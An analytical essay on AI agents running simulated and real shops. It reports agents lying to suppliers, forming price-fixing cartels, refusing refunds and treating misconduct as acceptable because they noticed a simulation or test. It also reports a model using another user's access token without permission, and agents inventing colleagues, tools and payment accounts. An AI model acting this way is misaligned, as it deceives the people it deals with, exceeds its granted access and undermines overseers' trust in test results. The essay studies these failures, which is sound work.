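Some of the agents clearly knew, at least at times, that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time" and called the notice at the end of the year "the simulation". Opus 4.8 reasoned about what "the sim" allowed. Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, sees this as part of a wider change, from models that often didn't realise they were AIs to models that understand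 their situation well.

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays an Andon Labs post describing the model recalling the benchmark's paper, including the price elasticity, reference price and base sales assigned to each product. These details are correct, so the paper was very probably in Fable 5.2's training data. Fable 5 similarly already had information about Oak's parcel in Pokémon.

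Fable 5.2 believed that a supplier's closure was staged and that a customer's complaint was a test. It was partly right, because the designers had deliberately included unreliable suppliers and demands for refunds. But it traded timidly, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargaining weakly, and it finished twelfth. Knowing that the world is simulated therefore doesn't always make an agent play ruthlessly.

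Defenders of the models argue that an honest agent can still be good at Diplomacy, a board game in which players routinely lie to each other, if it can tell games from reality. They add that the vending agent is told to care only about money, that it deals with suppliers that may cheat it, and that its lies harm nobody.

Critics reply that people who play Diplomacy have all accepted that the others may lie. Nobody told the vending agents that underhanded tactics were allowed, and many people would presumably run the simulated shop honestly even if they were scored only on money. Some critics think an instruction to do "whatever it takes" should lead a model to ask whether its user means it. The vending agent would have difficulty asking, because its prompt includes a warning that the company will provide no additional help.

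Instructions can change how agents behave. In Arike and colleagues' trading task, telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal nearly eliminated drift, and judging an agent solely on its balance may have a similar effect. The Manager Coercion Benchmark, cited by TechRepublic, tests how AI systems manage other AI systems, and a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. The Minecraft agents that corrected their own false reports had instructions to report honestly.

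But the instructions can't explain why models given the same task behave so differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol did. Something about each model must also affect how it interprets a demand for profit. Fable 5's first judgement also weakens the defence, because the model had explicitly said that its objection to price-fixing applied to simulations. This argument is weaker for the lies to suppliers, because Andon Labs quotes no such earlier objection to them.

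It is still unclear whether agents misbehaved because they believed they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' quotations show that some agents mentioned the simulation and some misbehaved. To establish a causal link, we would need to compare how often the same model lies when it thinks the suppliers are real and when it doesn't. A model may also have suspected it was being tested without writing that down.

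The game defence is harder to apply to one incident outside the vending simulation. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that researchers at Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change without giving it the necessary credentials. The model found another user's access token and used it without permission. This was also a test, and the model may have known that, but the task did not resemble a game with opponents.

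### Why do Anthropic's ratings look better?

Anthropic's own tests rank some of these models differently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models and other developers' models. It extends the Mythos 5 safety results to Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

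In the vending simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 was a partial step back from Opus 4.8. It grouped Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as models that deceived others and sought power over them. So the two companies disagree about whether Opus 4.8 behaves better than the two Mythos models.

Each result may be accurate for what it measured. Anthropic's rating covers many kinds of behaviour, so a model could do well overall and still behave badly under commercial pressure. A simulated year in which every lie can bring in money is a narrow test, but it may reveal conduct that a broad average hides. Anthropic also has an interest in rating its own models favourably, although it has published unfavourable findings about them.

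### Does misconduct pay?

Among Claude models, profit and misconduct seemed to rise and fall together for a while. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, and Opus 5.5 stopped taking part in cartels and earned less than Opus 5. The misconduct didn't necessarily produce the profit. Opus 4.7's business training, which also encouraged dishonesty, may have improved its trading and worsened its treatment of others.

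Fable 5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it lied and colluded but earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting. In the five arena games, it started every cartel and finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in those games. In an earlier comparison, it also beat Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer, though it joined some cartels.

Opus 5's record balance comes from the single-player version, which has no rivals, although TechRepublic presents it as the result of competition with other agents. Lies to suppliers may have contributed to the balance, but cartels and broken truces cannot have.

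Refusing refunds saves very little. GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six games in the arena comparison with Opus 5 and still won. That is about $109 a game, or roughly 1% of the balance that a leading agent reaches in a year. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. It was right about the penalty, but a company that measured more than a year's bank balance would probably also count lost customers.

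The evidence for differences between models is often weak. In an internal Andon Labs simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it many more chances to propose a deal. Andon Labs says this doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high. Fable 5 therefore sent roughly twelve times as many coordination emails, or more. But emails within a run are not independent, since one proposal can start a long exchange about the same cartel. A dozen runs therefore provide only a dozen independent observations of whether a model tends to collude, even if they contain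 thousands of emails.

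## Do the results carry over to real work?

Many failures from the simulated shops also occur when agents run real ones, but a high score in a game or simulation is a poor predictor of how well an agent does real work. Claude lost money when it first ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. After Anthropic gave the agent newer models and better tools, the shop made money in most weeks. A larger shop in San Francisco, which another Claude-based agent has run since April 2026, used up almost 40% of its budget in five months.

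### A shop in Anthropic's office

The office shop, Project Vend, is the closest comparison because it started from the same program as the simulation. In Latent Space's interview *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explain that they took almost the exact code of Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts, such as sales.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and email Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work. The staff also played the wholesalers, without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

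Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it priced badly. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began asking for metal cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Its steepest loss came from buying many cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

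Customers talked Claudius into many discounts and some free goods. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, because staff made up nearly all its customers. With that discount, any item marked up by less than a third sells at a loss. Claudius agreed, announced that it would abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of its decision or given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

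### The days as a person

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

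It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, where it supposedly learned that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After explaining this to the employees, it went back to work.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused or ended the episode. The episode closely resembles the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench, where a mistake about stock also grew into appeals to the authorities. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered there after noticing a true fact, but Claudius recovered with a false explanation, so its return to normal is not evidence that it had worked out what went wrong.

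### A manager and better records

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, which expanded to New York and London. Anthropic added a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let Claudius collect money before buying anything. The inventory now showed what Claudius had paid for each item.

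Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Petersson and Backlund recall that Claudius would cite a customer's difficult situation when asking for an exception, and its manager would grant it. Some nights the two agents talked until morning, and the conversation turned to "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so the manager had many of the same weaknesses. Critics in Pokémon harnesses similarly adopted the player's false beliefs.

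One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The resulting prices were higher and the delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The procedure and the visible costs also left Claudius with less to remember. We can't say how much any one change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and the customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

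Claudius remained easy to mislead. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had a machine in their newsroom, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

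### Cybertrucks for a dollar

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own estimate, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 and had taken in $40. It then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders.

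A customer had persuaded this agent to rate "trust" and "business" out of ten in each message, and it seemed to prioritize the ratings over profit. No agent in the first Vending-Bench came as close to replacing its goal. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents of the profit goal helped, whereas reminders had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet once it had concluded that its business had failed. The office agents apparently still accepted the profit goal but had neglected it to satisfy their customers.

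Agents also made things up to satisfy people. GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled shopping carts on Amazon, and when Petersson's co-founder challenged this, the model gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. A smaller OpenAI model invented a four-person pricing team. Other trouble came from the harness, which identified customers only by their display names. People copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a human had to approve every purchase.

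### Luna's shop and its staff

Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés, where a lead agent delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to sub-agents, according to Fortune (2026). The best documented is Andon Market in San Francisco. The agent in charge, Luna, received $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and was told to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two people.

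Luna did many of the individual jobs competently, but some of its decisions were strange. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale in the shop instead (Spider's Web, *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa*, 2026). Scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. Luna also charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

In its best-known failure, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans carried it out.

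Luna was no stricter when running on a newer model. In July, when Luna was using Claude Fable 5, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) puts revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI at about the same. Rent for those months was $37,500, so at this level of sales the shop would lose money even if stock, staff and the AI cost nothing. Running costs matter much less in the simulation, where they were only about 5% of what GPT-6 Astra earned.

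These losses don't show that a person would have done better, because nobody gave a human manager the same budget and an empty shop on the same street. The founders were also more interested in testing Luna than in retail margins. They had thought Luna was unlikely to meet its own forecast of a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

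Another agent, Mona, has managed a café in Stockholm since 18 April 2026. It hired an employee, set the menu and filed the paperwork for food permits, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). Mona runs about every 30 minutes to handle messages and tasks, so it is usually inactive when a customer comes in.

### Which failures occur in both settings?

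| Failure | Simulated shops | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on invented or mistaken facts | Took late goods for lost ones | Made up a payment account and a colleague |
| Losing track of notes or rules | Kept a dozen overlapping notes | Forgot the attendance policy, brought back discounts |
| Turning a small problem into a crisis | Reported the daily fee to the FBI | Declared a "nuclear" emergency over slow refunds |
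| Accepting terrible deals | Paid $9,000 for a worthless membership | Sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 |
| Giving goods away to please people | Not possible in the first version | The main problem in the office shops |
| Lying | Mostly to get better prices | Mostly to satisfy a customer |
| Price-fixing with rivals | Common in the arena | No reported cases |
| Mismanaging staff | No staff | Ignored lateness, overlooked labour law |

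The first half of the table is good evidence that some of the behavior seen in the simulation also occurs in real work. The "nuclear" emergency, for example, began when Andon Labs' staff didn't answer for about half an hour while customers wanted refunds. As in the FBI run, an agent mistook an ordinary delay for a disaster and wrote itself increasingly extreme messages about it.

The simulation missed the effect of friendly, persistent customers. In the first Vending-Bench, a formula determined sales, so nobody could ask for a discount. Petersson and Backlund had expected the agent running a real vending machine to study sales figures and try out new snacks. Instead, it spent much of its time on odd requests from people who enjoyed testing it. Office workers at AI companies are unusually determined to trick such an agent, so one running an ordinary shop might get fewer of these requests.

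Agents doing real work have mostly been too generous, while recent simulated ones have been ruthless. This is partly because the models differ. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 ran the early office shops, and later models behaved worst in the simulations. But Fable 5 excused a late employee in the real shop and started every cartel in its five arena games, so the setting probably matters too. Luna's instructions differed from Fable 5's in the arena, and treatment of an employee may not be comparable to treatment of rivals, so this evidence is only suggestive.

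Human supervision also hides part of the cost of real mistakes. People blocked or cancelled the MacBooks, the Cybertruck and the onion contract. In Vending-Bench, an agent bears the full consequences of a bad deal, so the simulation is the stricter test in this respect.

### What does a time horizon measure?

The best-known measure of long professional tasks is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. METR gives agents many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original method, if h is the human time for a task and H the time horizon, then

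P(success) = 1 / [1 + (h/H)^β]

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 406 hours in Pokémon Blue can't be compared with METR's figure, because they measure how long the agent took, so a slower agent would get a higher number. Human playing time isn't a good substitute either. The person who tried Vending-Bench got through 67 simulated days in five hours, so at that pace a full year would take about 27 hours. That matches METR's figure, but the simulated year consists of small, similar chores, and a bad day does little harm to later ones. METR's tasks require professional skills and a correct final result.

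Claude Opus 4.5 shows how different the two kinds of length are. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, discusses the time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes that METR gave the model. The same model spent four days in Pokémon failing to find a tree it needed to cut down.

Even results on METR's tasks may overstate how well models do real work. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

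OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes.

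In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches the same 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible tasks. Naam puts Google's figure at nine minutes and argues that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate what agents can do in real research by a factor of 33 to 41. Some of that gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the field might need only a tenth as long. The figures of 33 and 41 also rely on time horizons extrapolated from general capability scores rather than measured by METR. I think the comparison is good evidence that real tasks are harder for agents, but not a reliable estimate of how much harder.

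### Do good players make good workers?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Vending scores would not have predicted this. Astra set the record in Vending-Bench 2 and earned far more than Opus 5.5, yet the two are level on freelance work. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as either on the freelance projects but finished twelfth in the vending test. Claude Opus 4.8 got better at office workflows while its vending profits fell by more than half.

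These are only a few models, and picking out surprising cases is easy. A study would need to run about 29 models on both kinds of test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Even a clear correlation could be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Researchers would also have to check whether vending or game scores still predict success at work among models of similar general ability.

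The results may carry over because games and real jobs demand some of the same skills. In any long job, an agent has to record what it will need, find it again, and notice when a belief is wrong. Luna's forgotten policy is much the same failure as a Pokémon agent leaving a useful note unread, and a harness that kept better records helped in the office shop, as it had in the games. So an agent that struggles with these skills in a game will probably struggle with them at work, unless its trouble in the game had another cause, such as poor vision.

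Success in a game is much weaker evidence. Pokémon has one goal that never changes, a lost battle does little harm, and the model may have memorised the route. Luna also had a clear final goal, but no walkthrough covered what people on Union Street want to buy, and a bad purchase used up money it couldn't get back. Backlund has said that Luna can buy stock, set prices and staff the shop, but that making a profit may take something more strategic.

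OpenAI's figures also suggest that the kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code for running models. Monitoring can go on for days, but the agent has clear readings to check, as it does in a game. An agent that can play Pokémon for weeks may therefore be well suited to monitoring jobs and still be bad at running a shop.
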